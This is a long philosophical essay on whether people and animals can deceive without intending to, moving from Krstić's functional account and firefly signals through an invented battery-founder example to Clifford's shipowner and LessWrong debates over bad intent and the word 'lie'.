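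When a speaker acts on her words to her own detriment, her earnestness becomes good evidence that she isn't lying, but it may still be no evidence that she is right. Schwardmann and colleagues mention research on financial advisers who put their own money into the poorly performing funds they earned commission for selling. A client who learned this could stop suspecting such an adviser of lying, but would still be better off with a different fund.

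To learn about the battery from the founder's conviction, an investor has to find out whether a bad battery would have left her less convinced. One clue is when she formed the belief. The debaters' answers diverged only after they had a side to argue, so an estimate the founder wrote down before she had a company to save is better evidence than one from last week. Another clue is how people without her stake interpret the same results. In two of the tournaments, the judges answered the debaters' questions and came slightly closer to the truth than the debaters did. A third clue is whether she has ever given up a claim that was helping her raise money. If she once withdrew a promise about charging speed after a bad test, bad results can evidently change her mind, and it means more that she still says ten years.

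But a founder's conviction is not evidence against her. The founder whose tests were sound is as earnest as the one who explained away her test results, and an investor who distrusted everyone who sounded certain would reject both.

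## Can someone deceive without intending to?

Suppose the founder who explained away her poor test results raises money using her ten-year claim. Her investors believe the false claim because she made it, and she made it because she badly wanted it to be true. On the traditional definition, she has not deceived them, because she never meant anyone to believe something false.

Philosophers who think deception requires intention have a good reason. If causing a false belief were enough, every honest mistake that misled someone would be a deception. Alfred Mele, whose account of self-deception requires no intention, accepts something close to this consequence. He once told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk. Mele believed it, but the keys weren't there. He says he unintentionally deceived his son. His view has some support in ordinary English, since people say "unless I am deceived"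 when they mean "unless I am mistaken".

Vladimir Krstić rejects the example in his 2025 book *Deception and Self-Deception*. He points out that people also say "my memory deceived me", where "deceived" means only "misled". He then borrows J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents. Two neighbours keep their donkeys in one field. If a man shoots his neighbour's donkey because he takes it for his own, he kills it by mistake. If he aims at his own donkey, but it moves and he hits his neighbour's, he kills it by accident. Mele wanted his son to believe the keys were on the desk, so the belief was no accident, but its falsity was a mistake. Krstić thinks neither mistakes nor accidents can be deception, because deceiving someone is a kind of success.

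Requiring intention excludes both. But it also excludes every creature that cannot form intentions, and biologists describe many of those as deceivers.

### Fireflies and false alarms

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow. When a female on the ground flashes back, the male lands and they mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can give the same answering flash, and they eat the males that land. Another standard example of animal deception is a low-ranking vervet monkey called Kitui, who gave leopard alarms whenever a strange male tried to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees, and the stranger stayed away. Kitui may have meant to mislead the other monkeys, but the firefly presumably doesn't intend to mislead the males.

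Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, say that a definition must distinguish deception from error, and should preferably cover the cases that scientists and ordinary people recognise, human or not. Requiring intention distinguishes deception from error but doesn't cover all of those cases. Biologists and philosophers have proposed at least three other ways to exclude accidents.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms starts from a measure of information. The information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

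I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q given m) / P(q))

so a signal carries positive information about a state if it makes that state more probable. It carries misinformation if it makes a false state more probable or the true one less probable. Suppose a mate is waiting in 10 per cent of the places a male flies over and a predator in 5 per cent. Mates always answer his flash and predators answer half the time. After an answer, the probability of a mate is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025), or 80 per cent, and the probability of a predator is 20 per cent. If a predator sent the answer, it carries misinformation, because it has made a mate eight times as probable (3 bits) when there is none.

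The same flash also makes the predator four times as probable (2 bits), and a predator really is there. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the flash stops being deceptive once males' behaviour already allows for predators. It quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who agree that the flash seems deceptive but argue that it "is not actually misleading". Their claim is hard to accept, because the male lands in response to a signal for a mate, and there is no mate.

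Honest errors can also misinform, so Skyrms adds that sending the signal must systematically benefit the sender. If it does, a process such as natural selection keeps the signal in use, and its effect on the receiver is no accident. Skyrms also requires that the receiver suffer, while other versions require only that the signal mislead it. Kitui's false alarms meet all these conditions. But if he mistakes a bush for a leopard, his call misinforms the group without meeting them all, because he doesn't systematically benefit from such mistakes.

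Artiga and Paternotte object that deceivers don't always gain and their victims don't always lose. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking him, it was surely deception, though nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything. People also tell white lies that help the hearer and leave the speaker slightly worse off. Some deception doesn't seem to involve signals either. An insect that looks like a twig fools birds, but it isn't clearly signalling to them.

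Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, defines deception by exploitation instead of benefit and harm. On his account, a signal is deceptive if it makes a state of the world other than the actual one seem more probable, and so gets the receiver to do something that would be beneficial in that state. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the benefits of receivers' responses. Landing benefits a male firefly when a mate is there. The predator's flash makes a mate seem more probable, and predators go on flashing because males go on landing. The benefits need not go to the sender, so deception can be altruistic. Birch also wants to avoid counting useful but ambiguous information as deceptive. A monkey with one call for two predators makes both seem more probable whenever either appears, yet the other monkeys are better off for hearing it.

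Artiga and Paternotte argue that something is deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of stopping someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it actually causes misinformation. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they thump, so their function is to pump. Predatory fireflies give the mating flash because it made males take them for mates, so its function is to misinform. Capuchin monkeys give alarm calls because the calls have been right often enough, so a capuchin that calls by mistake is not deceiving anyone. Intentions can also give things functions, as a designer's intention does for a screwdriver. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his statement had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to.

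But subordinate capuchins also give the same call when there is no predator, to distract dominant monkeys from food. So the call must be able to have different functions in different situations, and Krstić includes this in his conditions.

### People who know the result but not the cause

Krstić argues that some people are in the firefly's position. They know that a behaviour gets them what they want, but not that it does so by misleading others. For a behaviour M, a result F and a context C, his four conditions for deception are:

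- F is the result of M in C.
- M produces F in C by misleading.
- The function of M in C is to mislead.
- Partly because it has this function, M helps to mislead someone.

For the predatory firefly, M is the answering flash, F is a meal, and C is a *Photinus* male overhead. Krstić says that the last two conditions are enough for deception, and that the first two usually explain why it happens. A hog-nosed snake plays dead because this deters predators, but it also deceives a passing animal that is fooled and would never have eaten it.

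He distinguishes a function from a result by how direct the effect is. On his view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is the result. If a swindler tells someone that an uncle in Nigeria has left her a fortune and asks for ten dollars to release it, the function of the lie is to make her believe the story, and the result is the ten dollars. If she sees through the lie but pays out of pity, the swindler gets the result without deceiving her.

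Following the philosopher Justin Garson, Krstić takes the function of a thing, such as a behaviour, to be whatever natural selection or a comparable process recently selected it for. In people, the process can be cultural. A habit could also acquire a function within one person's life if it outlasts other habits because of what it does.

Krstić's best example is belladonna, a plant whose extract dilates the pupils. Women in Renaissance Venice used it to look more beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils widen when they look at someone who arouses them, and that men find women with large pupils more attractive. Krstić's explanation is that the women looked beautiful because they gave a false impression of arousal. They could not have intended to give it, because they thought large pupils were simply beautiful, as blue eyes might be. If the explanation is right, they deceived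 people without knowing it. But it requires their admirers to have formed a false impression, which Krstić thinks was subconscious. If men simply liked large pupils and did not take them, even subconsciously, as a sign of anything, the drug misled no one.

His other main example is the advice that academic job candidates should present a calm, confident professional persona instead of being themselves. According to a figure Krstić cites, 3.5 per cent of people with PhDs get an academic post, so candidates are under strong pressure to look perfect. He argues that most candidates who follow the advice intend only to get the job, although the advice works by making the committee think they are better suited to it than they are. This is less convincing than the belladonna case, because a nervous candidate who acts confident will almost certainly realise that the committee will think he is confident.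 If he foresees this and accepts it for the sake of the job, many philosophers would say that he intends it indirectly. Krstić's claim is more plausible for a candidate who has rehearsed for so long that he no longer thinks of it as acting.

People may even deceive while meaning not to. Someone who is unusually kind at the start of a relationship may deceive their partner while sincerely wanting to be loved as they are. Shakespeare's Juliet plays dead to escape a marriage, and expects a letter from Friar Laurence to tell Romeo of the plan. The letter never arrives, and Romeo thinks she is dead. On Krstić's view she has deceived him, because playing dead did what it was supposed to do. But playing dead got that function from her intention to fool her family, so the example shows only that people who intend to deceive someone can deceive someone else without intending to.

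### Self-deception without a plan

The puzzles about self-deception come from supposing that a self-deceiver already knows the truth and has a plan he must hide from himself. They disappear if deceiving requires neither. In his 2025 paper, Krstić says that a person deceives himself about something if a desire, emotion, interest or unconscious strategy leads him to behave in a way whose function in that context is to mislead, and he is misled as a result.

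His example is a man who thinks he is good at his job but keeps failing at it. After each failure he feels anxious, blames his boss, and feels better. He may know that blaming his boss calms him, but not that it does so by misleading him. This is not paradoxical, because he never believes that he is bad at his job and never tries to fool himself. The boss may sometimes be at fault, and then the same complaint misleads nobody. The function of the excuse need not be to mislead him. Perhaps people make such excuses because colleagues believe them, and end up believing them too.

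Mele would explain the same man's behaviour by his bias. People demand more evidence for a conclusion when being wrong about it would harm them more, so a man with a lot to lose will be slow to conclude that he is bad at his job. Krstić replies that the function of this bias is to avoid harmful errors, not to mislead, so anyone it misleads has made a mistake. But both explanations fit the same behaviour. The founder who checks her equipment only after bad results might be guarding against the more harmful error or shielding herself from the truth.

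The book therefore adds the condition that self-deceivers are not "being themselves". To judge this, an observer should compare how a person reasons now with how she normally reasons. If the founder rechecked good and bad results alike at her previous company, but rechecks only the bad ones now that she has a stake in the results, that is a sign of self-deception. Krstić prefers this test to asking what impartial people with the same evidence would conclude. Such people might have called Ignaz Semmelweis self-deceived, because his claim that doctors should disinfect their hands went against the medical theories of his day.

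The condition has odd consequences. Krstić imagines Hanna, who normally jumps to conclusions and, if she did so now, would conclude that her partner is unfaithful. Because she badly wants him to be faithful, she reasons carefully and correctly concludes that he is. Krstić counts her as self-deceived, since she is wrong about why she reasoned as she did. Few people would say that of someone who reached the truth by good reasoning. The same test also seems not to count someone who has always explained away bad news as self-deceived. Krstić replies that a person's normal reasoning is how she would reason without the motive, so a lifelong habit can still be self-deceptive. But then observers have to guess how she would reason without the motive, and her past conduct may not help them.

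### A pitch that survives because it misleads

The functional account applies most clearly to people who repeat themselves, as founders do. Suppose a founder has two true sentences to use with investors. Sentence A is "We have tested the battery's lifetime for eight months." Sentence B is "We have three years of laboratory work behind this battery." As with the palterer, most of the three years went on charging speed, but this founder thinks B describes the company fairly. She tries each sentence on 40 investors, notices that they respond better to B, and drops A. Afterwards someone asks the investors who heard B what they took it to mean. All the numbers are invented.

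| What investors heard and understood | Investors | Invested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| B, understood correctly | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| B, taken to mean three years of lifetime tests | 20 | 10 | 50% |

B brought in 12 investors and A only 4. Investors who understood B were no keener than those who heard A, so B's whole advantage came from the misunderstanding. The founder knows only that B works, but all four of Krstić's conditions hold: saying B to investors brings in money, it does so by misleading them, she kept B because it brings in money, and half of the investors who hear B end up misled.

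If the investors who understood B had been just as keen as those who misread it, she would have kept B for some other reason, perhaps because it sounds livelier, and the misunderstanding would have been an accident. So on the functional account, not every successful pitch that leaves people with a false belief is deceptive. The honestly mistaken founder also tells investors something false that they like, but her slide says ten years because her tests showed ten years, and it would have said six if they had shown six.

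The first time the founder used B, she misled investors by mistake. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They consider this closer to a collective error than to deception, since the misuse did not spread because of its effects. Likewise, a sentence becomes deceptive only after it has stayed in use for a while because it misleads people. They accept that nobody can say exactly how long that takes, but functions can reflect quite recent history. A new salesman who receives B in a script would then deceive from his first day, as a young firefly does, even though he has never chosen between sentences.

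The signalling accounts can give a different answer. If the battery turns out well and the investors get rich, the founder has not deceived them on Skyrms's version, because they have suffered no harm. She has deceived them on the functional account, because they still believed in tests that never took place.

Stories about motives probably develop the same way. A founder who has often described why she left her old job will have dropped the details that bored people and kept the ones that moved them. If she ended up with a version because it makes her sound more devoted to the climate than she is, it deceives people even if she now remembers it that way.

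### How could anyone tell?

We have no table like the one above for the founder's story about why she left her job. She didn't write down the versions she dropped, and listeners may have liked the surviving one for several reasons. Krstić concedes in his paper that defining deception and identifying it are separate tasks, and that some cases remain unclear. A man who ignores signs that his wife married him for money may be misleading himself, or he may just be avoiding something painful. The concession is reasonable, since intentions can be hard to identify too. But an email can at least reveal an intention, while identifying a function requires knowing why a habit persisted, and one person's life seldom provides enough comparisons to show this.

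The function Krstić assigns to a behaviour also depends on where he stops in its chain of effects. In his book he says that if a behaviour secures someone's practical interests by misleading, then misleading is its function, because that is its nearest effect. But the nearest effect of belladonna is wide pupils, followed by the false impression and then the admiration. Artiga, Schulte and Fresco have argued against him that some functions are more distant effects. If the function of belladonna was to make women attractive, misleading people was only a means to it, and the women were not deceivers in Krstić's sense. Whether these women deceived anyone therefore depends on what functions are, which philosophers would have to settle first.

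He answers a charge of circularity more successfully. The charge is that he uses cases such as belladonna to support his account, and then uses the account to show that these cases are deception. He replies that Skyrms's and Birch's accounts, which they devised for animals, also count these cases as deception. This is a good reply to anyone who already thinks that one definition should cover both fireflies and people, but others can say that human deception is a different thing.

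In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez makes the more technical objection that functional theories, Skyrms's in particular, class some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. *Deception as Mimicry* defends a functionalist account, on which deception is a kind of mimicry, against objections by Birch and by Fallis and Lewis.

### Responsibility instead of function

A debate in medical ethics offers another way to separate deception from error. It began when Hardman, in *Pretending to care*, questioned whether clinicians' deception depends only on patients' beliefs. According to Colgrove (2022), in *Deception, intention and clinical practice*, Hardman defined deception in medicine as introducing or sustaining a patient's false belief about their condition or treatment. In one of his examples, an acupuncturist tells a patient that a disruption of his "vital energy" is causing his back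 pain. She believes this based on research that is not considered credible in modern medicine. Hardman suggested that she might be deceiving the patient unintentionally.

Colgrove thinks that dropping the requirement of intention leads to absurdity. He imagines a patient with diabetes who is convinced that if his doctor tells him to monitor his blood sugar, that proves all doctors are pawns of the drug companies. The doctor gives this advice, which is correct, and so sustains his false belief. Without a requirement of intention, Colgrove says, she has deceived him. Hardman's definition may not cover this case, because the patient's belief is about doctors rather than his condition or treatment. But the example would fit if the patient instead took the advice as proof that diabetes is a hoax.

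In his reply, *Unintentional deception still deceives*, Hardman (2023) admits that his definition was too broad but says that it should require responsibility, not intention. On this revised definition, the doctor presumably doesn't deceive, since she isn't responsible for the conclusion her patient draws, but the acupuncturist may well be responsible for relying on poor research. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that we often rightly hold people responsible for deceiving unintentionally, for example when they should have taken more care with the facts.

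A third contribution, *Deception in medicine* (2023), argues that the acupuncturist doesn't lie but does deceive, and can be said to do so intentionally. It reaches the same conclusion about a hypothetical case of Colgrove's, in which neither the acupuncturist nor her patient believes the "vital energy" explanation she gives, but he plays along. Colgrove says she has not deceived him, because he acquires no false belief. He acquires none about his back, but he may still be wrong about what she thinks.

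Intention, responsibility and function give different answers about several of these people:

| Case | Intention | Responsibility | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele and the keys | No | Only if he should have checked | No |
| Doctor advising the diabetic patient | No | No | No |
| Sincere acupuncturist | No | Yes, if she should have known better | Yes, if the explanation survives because it misleads |
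| Venetian women using belladonna | No | No; they could not have known | Yes, if large pupils gave a false impression |
| Founder who keeps sentence B | No | Yes, if she should have noticed | Yes |

The main weakness of the responsibility test is that people must decide whether someone is at fault before they can say whether she deceived anyone. Colgrove had complained that Hardman confused whether care is deceptive with whether it is right, and Hardman agreed that these are separate questions. Responsibility need not mean blame, but it is hard to see what else would make Mele responsible when he should have checked his desk but not when he had no reason to. The test also treats a founder who carelessly misreads a graph once the same as a founder whose pitch depends on misreading. The functional account distinguishes the two without deciding whether either is at fault.

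### What the word would lose

Most people hear "she deceived us" as an accusation about someone's state of mind. An investor who hears it will assume that the founder knew the truth and may do it again when it suits her. If the word also covers fireflies and Venetian women, the investor can no longer assume this, and a founder who really lied can answer that everybody deceives people in some sense. Colgrove adds that requiring intention gives clear answers, at least in principle, and that those who require it have other words for other failings. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics just to get home on time, without caring what his patient believes, is probably bullshitting, but he isn't deceiving if he doesn't mean to mislead.

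Krstić thinks that nothing is lost by dropping the intention requirement, because those who intend to mislead still count as deceivers. He calls them "deceitful" and uses "deceptive" for anyone whose behaviour has the function of misleading. Artiga and Paternotte add that a definition requiring intention leaves it unclear whether monkeys deceive, since observers often cannot tell whether a monkey intends anything. This is a good reason for biologists to use the broader word, but a weaker one for investors, who can question a founder.

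Much of this disagreement is about labels. The traditional vocabulary uses "deceive" for the liar and "mislead" for everyone else, so it groups the founder who keeps sentence B with Mele. But from Mele's point of view, the right answer would have served his son just as well, and Mele would gladly have given it, whereas correcting the investors' misunderstanding would cost the founder most of her money. Some biologists already call cases like hers "functional deception", and the adjective helps prevent readers from assuming a plot.

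The difference also affects what investors should do. If they ask the founder whether she meant to mislead them, she will sincerely say no and leave the sentence in the pitch. It is better to tell her what people take it to mean. If she then replaces it with the eight months, she was misleading them without knowing it. If she keeps it, she now knows that it misleads people, and even the traditional definition may apply to her.

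## Is a sincere speaker to blame for misleading people?

Suppose an investor tells the founder that people take "three years of laboratory work" to mean three years of lifetime tests. The founder had never thought of this. She is horrified and stops using the sentence at once. People who have already invested because of it may accept that she meant no harm and still think she should have noticed sooner.

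The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford made the best-known case for blaming sincere people in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have warned him that it may not be seaworthy, and repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to distrust the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

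Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He grants that the man believed in his ship but says this "can in no wise help him", because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thinks it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022), he seems to use "evidence" to mean experience and reasoning that bear on whether a belief is true. The ship's past voyages are evidence of a kind, but the owner's wish to think well of the builders is not evidence about the hull.

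Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and arrives safely. He thinks the owner is just as guilty, since he "would only have been not found out". The owner's guilt depends on how he came by his belief, not on whether it was true. Suppose that 100 owners talk themselves out of an inspection and 20 of their ships sink. If people blamed only those 20 owners, they would excuse 80 others who took the same risk with other people's lives. The 20 owe something to the families of the dead, but they were no more careless than the rest. Likewise, if the battery happens to last ten years, the investors will get rich, but that won't show that the founder had any grounds for her claim.

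Unlike the shipowner, the people in Clifford's second example persuade others. They publicly accuse the teachers of a minority religion of using unfair means to take children from their guardians. An inquiry clears the teachers and finds that the accusers could easily have discovered the truth. Clifford says the accusers would not have been honourable men even if the inquiry had found the teachers guilty, because they had made the accusation without proper grounds.

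### Can people help what they believe?

Clifford considers the objection that the owner's action was wrong, but not his belief. A man could be certain that his ship was sound and still think it his duty to have it examined before trusting lives to it. Clifford agrees about the duty, but he argues that nobody who is already convinced, or who wants to be, can investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The founder who rechecks only her bad results is a good example, since her belief determines which tests she distrusts. Still, a deluded owner would endanger nobody if an independent inspector examined every ship, so the objection seems partly right. An owner's belief matters so much in Clifford's story because the passengers have nothing else to protect them.

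The objection that people don't choose their beliefs is harder to answer. Nobody could believe that Paris is in Spain in return for a thousand pounds, and it seems unfair to blame people for things they can't control. Clifford, quoted in The Marginalian (2017), says that the owner was responsible because he had "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". The owner could not simply decide to trust the ship, but he could decide whether to order an inspection and whether to dwell on Providence when a doubt came up.

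This reply justifies blaming only people who knew what they were doing. The shipowner noticed his doubts and stifled them. On Mele's account of self-deception, the founder may never have noticed that she was treating good and bad results differently, in which case she didn't knowingly work herself into her belief. Her fault would be carelessness. She could have kept a list of which tests she repeated, or asked a colleague without shares in the company to read the results, so it is fair to blame her for not taking these precautions, especially because other people's money depended on her. But this is a less serious accusation than the one Clifford makes against the shipowner.

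William James, replying to Clifford, defended believing without sufficient evidence when evidence can't settle a question and the choice can't wait. His defense doesn't apply to the shipowner, who could have had the hull examined, or to the founder, who could have run the lifetime test.

### A quarrel over good intentions

Clifford invented his shipowner, so he can be sure that the man stifled his doubts, but we can judge real speakers only by their words and conduct. In 2017 a long dispute about this began among "rationalists", people who use blogs and the forum LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

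Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, argued in *Assuming Positive Intent* (2017) that people in such communities should presume one another's good intentions. He thought almost everyone in them was nearly always trying to do good by their own lights. He offered to bet that he could talk to anyone in a given conflict and summarise their intentions in a way that they would endorse, that an impartial observer would find accurate, and that reflected well on them. He also called the expectation of good intentions a public good, and said that critics who attack other people's intentions are "burning the commons".

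Soares thought losing trust in someone's judgement was very different from losing trust that they were pursuing the common good. He did not say that well-meant actions turn out well, and he accepted that well-meaning people also act on instincts for status and popularity.

Benjamin Hoffman, in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, replied that Soares had left out a large class of cases between malice and honest error. His example is a company that runs A/B tests, trying different versions of its marketing on customers and keeping whichever attracts the most. If nobody asks why customers like the winning version, the company is saying whatever sells, true or not. Hoffman had criticised several effective altruist organisations, and he reports that people there answered, in effect, that they had never held a secret meeting and decided to lie. He saw obvious problems with vouching for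 one's own honesty. He also thought the reply missed the point, because an organisation's public statements could show a pattern of distortion whatever its staff felt.

Other writers joined in, and the argument went on for years, partly because people treated three questions as one: what happened in the speaker's mind, what other people should do to protect themselves, and which word to use. Someone can agree with Soares on one question and with Hoffman on another.

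### What happened in the speaker's mind?

Hoffman's example works even if a company starts with mostly true slogans. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it has 18 true slogans and 2 false ones, and each false slogan is five times as likely to win the test as each true one because its writer didn't have to keep to what the product can do. The winner will be false about 36 per cent of the time. If the company chooses ten sentences for an advertisement this way, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 per cent. This can happen without anyone at the company thinking of deceiving people. If true slogans sold better, though, true ones would tend to win.

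Hoffman went further and wrote that mens rea, the legal term for a guilty mind, "is not really a thing". Two commenters objected strongly. One, who had practised criminal law, said that courts infer people's states of mind from their conduct all the time. If someone points a gun and fires, jurors may presume that he meant to shoot, but he can rebut this with evidence that he thought the gun was unloaded. The commenter also distinguished someone who unknowingly reasons badly about sunk costs from someone who exploits the same fallacy on purpose.

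The other commenter, Alexander Gordon-Brown, listed people who do know what they are doing, such as the unfaithful partner who covers up an affair and the insurance salesman who sells a policy he knows the customer doesn't need. He thought such cases were extremely common. This seems right, and Hoffman partly conceded the point. Hoffman replied that no single thing called a guilty mind can be assessed directly in every case, and that public standards have to concern conduct, especially since people often deceive themselves. This claim about evidence is much easier to defend than his original one.

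Zack M. Davis, another writer on LessWrong, tried in 2020 to explain what Hoffman's middle cases consist of. He proposed that we recognise intent by its effects. If someone scrambles the books on a shelf while their owner is out of the room, and she sorts them again when she notices, that is good evidence that she wants them in order. Davis called behaviour that steers towards a goal in this way "algorithmic intent", whether or not the person is conscious of the goal. Someone who forgets to carry the one and says that 143 plus 28 is 161 will correct the answer as soon as anyone points out the mistake. A father who has resolved to speak calmly to his teenage son, but loses his temper just when calm isn't getting him his way, is not making that kind of mistake.

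This idea is close to functional deception, but it relies on different evidence. Krstić's account depends on why a behaviour survived, which is often impossible to find out later. Davis's test depends on how the behaviour responds to interference, so people can apply it now by correcting the speaker and seeing whether the mistake returns. An honest mistake should go away, while one that keeps coming back in a form that benefits the speaker probably has a purpose.

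The direction of a speaker's errors is evidence too. Suppose a founder has made 20 mistakes in public about her battery. If each was as likely to undersell the battery as to oversell it, the chance that 18 or more would oversell it is about 1 in 5,000. Unless a hostile critic had compiled the list and left out mistakes that undersold the battery, that would be strong evidence of a bias, though it would not show whether she knew of it.

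One reader objected that Davis's definition covers too much, since pale skin helps people make vitamin D but nobody intends to be pale for that reason. Another replied that we should talk about intent only when it helps predict what something will do, and that skin colour can be explained well without it. This narrows the definition, but it still covers many things people would not ordinarily call intent.

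Davis also describes a sincere denial that is contradicted by what the speaker said earlier. A player finds a loophole in an online game and tells teammates not to mention it to the administrators. When the administrators later accuse the player of cheating, the player is outraged, protests that nobody could have known it was against the rules, and only afterwards remembers asking the others to keep quiet. That request shows that the player once knew, or at least suspected, what the administrators would think. An old email from the founder asking a colleague not to show investors a certain graph would be similar evidence.

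Another reader suggested asking what the speaker would have said if nothing had depended on the answer. Suppose a man tells a friend that he will arrive in ten minutes, and he takes twenty. If he would have said "twenty" at once to someone who asked him privately, the reader counts his answer as a lie, even though he never thought of "ten" as untrue. If he would still have said "ten", because he had made hopeful assumptions without noticing, the reader doesn't count it as a lie. The debaters who persuaded themselves in fifteen minutes seem to have been mostly like the man who would still have said "ten", since paying them more for accuracy made no clear difference.

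### What should other people do?

Soares thought too many accusations would destroy trust within a community. Hoffman thought a community that defends itself only when it has unambiguous evidence of bad intent will attract more people who exploit it. He also asked why people would be so quick to suspect bad intent if it were as rare as Soares believed.

Commenters answered that question well. Trusting a swindler can ruin someone, whereas avoiding an honest person usually does little harm. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, it makes sense to avoid anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being a swindler, and about ten of every eleven people avoided near that threshold will be honest. So people's readiness to suspect one another is not evidence that bad intent is common. But the calculation covers only private caution. A public accusation also harms the accused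 and everyone who then has to take sides, and the accuser doesn't bear most of that harm.

On LessWrong, where Hoffman also posted *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, a reader observed that accusers have motives too, and that people often accuse their rivals of bad faith because the charge needs little evidence and sounds convincing. The reader asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he was demanding of others. "Nope! Good point," Hoffman replied, adding that he didn't want people to gang up on individuals and replace them with others who would face the same incentives. Another reader said that an earlier post of Hoffman's had a lot of good material, but that the part that stuck was its comparison of an organisation to a confidence game. This gives Soares some support, because the suggestion of fraud had overshadowed the evidence for that reader. Hoffman answered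 that his earlier, milder posts had drawn little public response.

Soares later moved towards Hoffman's position on protection. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. People in the movement argued about whether he had cynically used them or had sincerely wanted to do good but been reckless. Soares wrote in 2023 that he doubted it was clearly one or the other. In his experience, most people who exploit a community tell themselves that what they are doing is fine, and they may partly believe in its values. He suggested calling anyone with a pattern of harmful effects a "malefactor", whatever their intentions, and said that communities should treat arguments about malice mostly as recreation. He admitted that he didn't know how to strengthen communities' defences without also hurting innocent people.

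This doesn't contradict his 2017 essay, since you can think well of someone's intentions and still not lend them money. But a person's intentions do affect what it makes sense to do next. A commenter remembered a racing cyclist who accepted a drink from a rider on another team and then threw the bottle into a ditch. The man deciding whether to expel him talked to him first and found that he apparently hadn't understood the customs of the sport. Explaining those customs can help a confused cyclist, but it wouldn't have taught anything to one who acted out of spite. Evidence about intentions may also turn up later. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud after former colleagues testified against him, but his customers had already lost access to their money.

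Davis's *Assume Bad Faith* (2023) argues that hidden motives are normal. Davis defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, so a soldier who waves a flag of surrender and then fires acts in bad faith, while a uniformed soldier who simply shoots does not. On this definition nearly everybody is sometimes in bad faith, and it would be absurd to exile people for it. He recommends that people usually discuss the claim itself rather than the motives behind it. If that fails, they should name a specific motive, which the other person can then dispute.

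He illustrates this with a factory that wants to expand onto a wetland. The law protects birds but not wetlands, so the owner and an environmental group argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Neither side really cares about the answer. If someone is allowed to point this out, the public has a better chance of learning what the gas does, and the two sides can bargain about the land.

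Critics objected that most people who use the phrase "bad faith" mean deliberate misrepresentation, so Davis's evidence that hidden motives are common doesn't show that bad faith in their sense is common. One reviewer added that the advice to assume good faith is mainly meant to stop quarrels from escalating, which it can do even if the assumption is sometimes false.

Davis also argues that listeners seldom need to distinguish bias from deception. If someone calls a green apple red, a listener who believes it is wrong about the apple, whether the speaker was lying or wearing rose-tinted glasses. The main exception he allows is that liars resist correction more strongly. But the distinction also matters to investors, because a biased founder's raw test results are probably real, so an investor can ignore her forecast and read the data, whereas he can't trust a liar's data either.

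### Should "lie" cover sincere claims?

In *Against Lie Inflation* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an argument with a person who used "lie" for honest reports of unconsciously biased beliefs. Her example, much like the founder, was a technology entrepreneur so caught up in hype that he makes absurdly optimistic predictions. Alexander objects that everybody is biased to some degree, so this usage makes everybody a liar, and nobody learns anything from hearing that someone is one.

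To put his point in numbers, a label that fits a share p of people carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, the same measure used for the firefly's flash.

| Share of people who count as liars | Information in "she is a liar" | Information in "she is not a liar" | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
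| 100% | 0 bits | Never true | 0 bits |

Alexander doesn't think every label should fit half the population, although such a label conveys the most information on average. "Murderer" would be a much worse word if it referred to the more murderous half of humanity. He insists only that a label shouldn't fit everyone.

He expects three harms from the wider use of "lie". People who might have listened if told they were biased will become angry and defensive when called liars. Unscrupulous people will prove that someone is a "liar" in the weak sense and then treat him as one in the strong sense. Real liars will benefit most, because the accusation will no longer alarm anyone.

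Davis replied that the woman Alexander had argued with never said that everyone lies. She only drew the boundary more widely than Alexander did, and a label that fits, say, 30 per cent of people still carries 1.7 bits of information. Davis also objected to choosing a definition by its social effects. He wrote that if Elijah's statements are deceptive, they don't stop being deceptive because the word would make Elijah angry. And people can abuse a narrow definition too, by passing off lies as lesser faults. He quoted someone whose colleagues routinely told clients that a feature already existed when it didn't, and who suspected that the colleagues told themselves they weren't lying.

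Alexander answered that people design definitions, as they design programming languages, so it is reasonable to ask what mistakes a definition will cause. If programmers keep forgetting semicolons, that is a good argument against a language that crashes without them. This reply seems fair when the mistake is misunderstanding, but the anger of the accused is a weaker reason, since true accusations make people angry too. Alexander's best argument is that most people already understand "lie" to mean a deliberate falsehood, and Coleman and Kay's findings support him.

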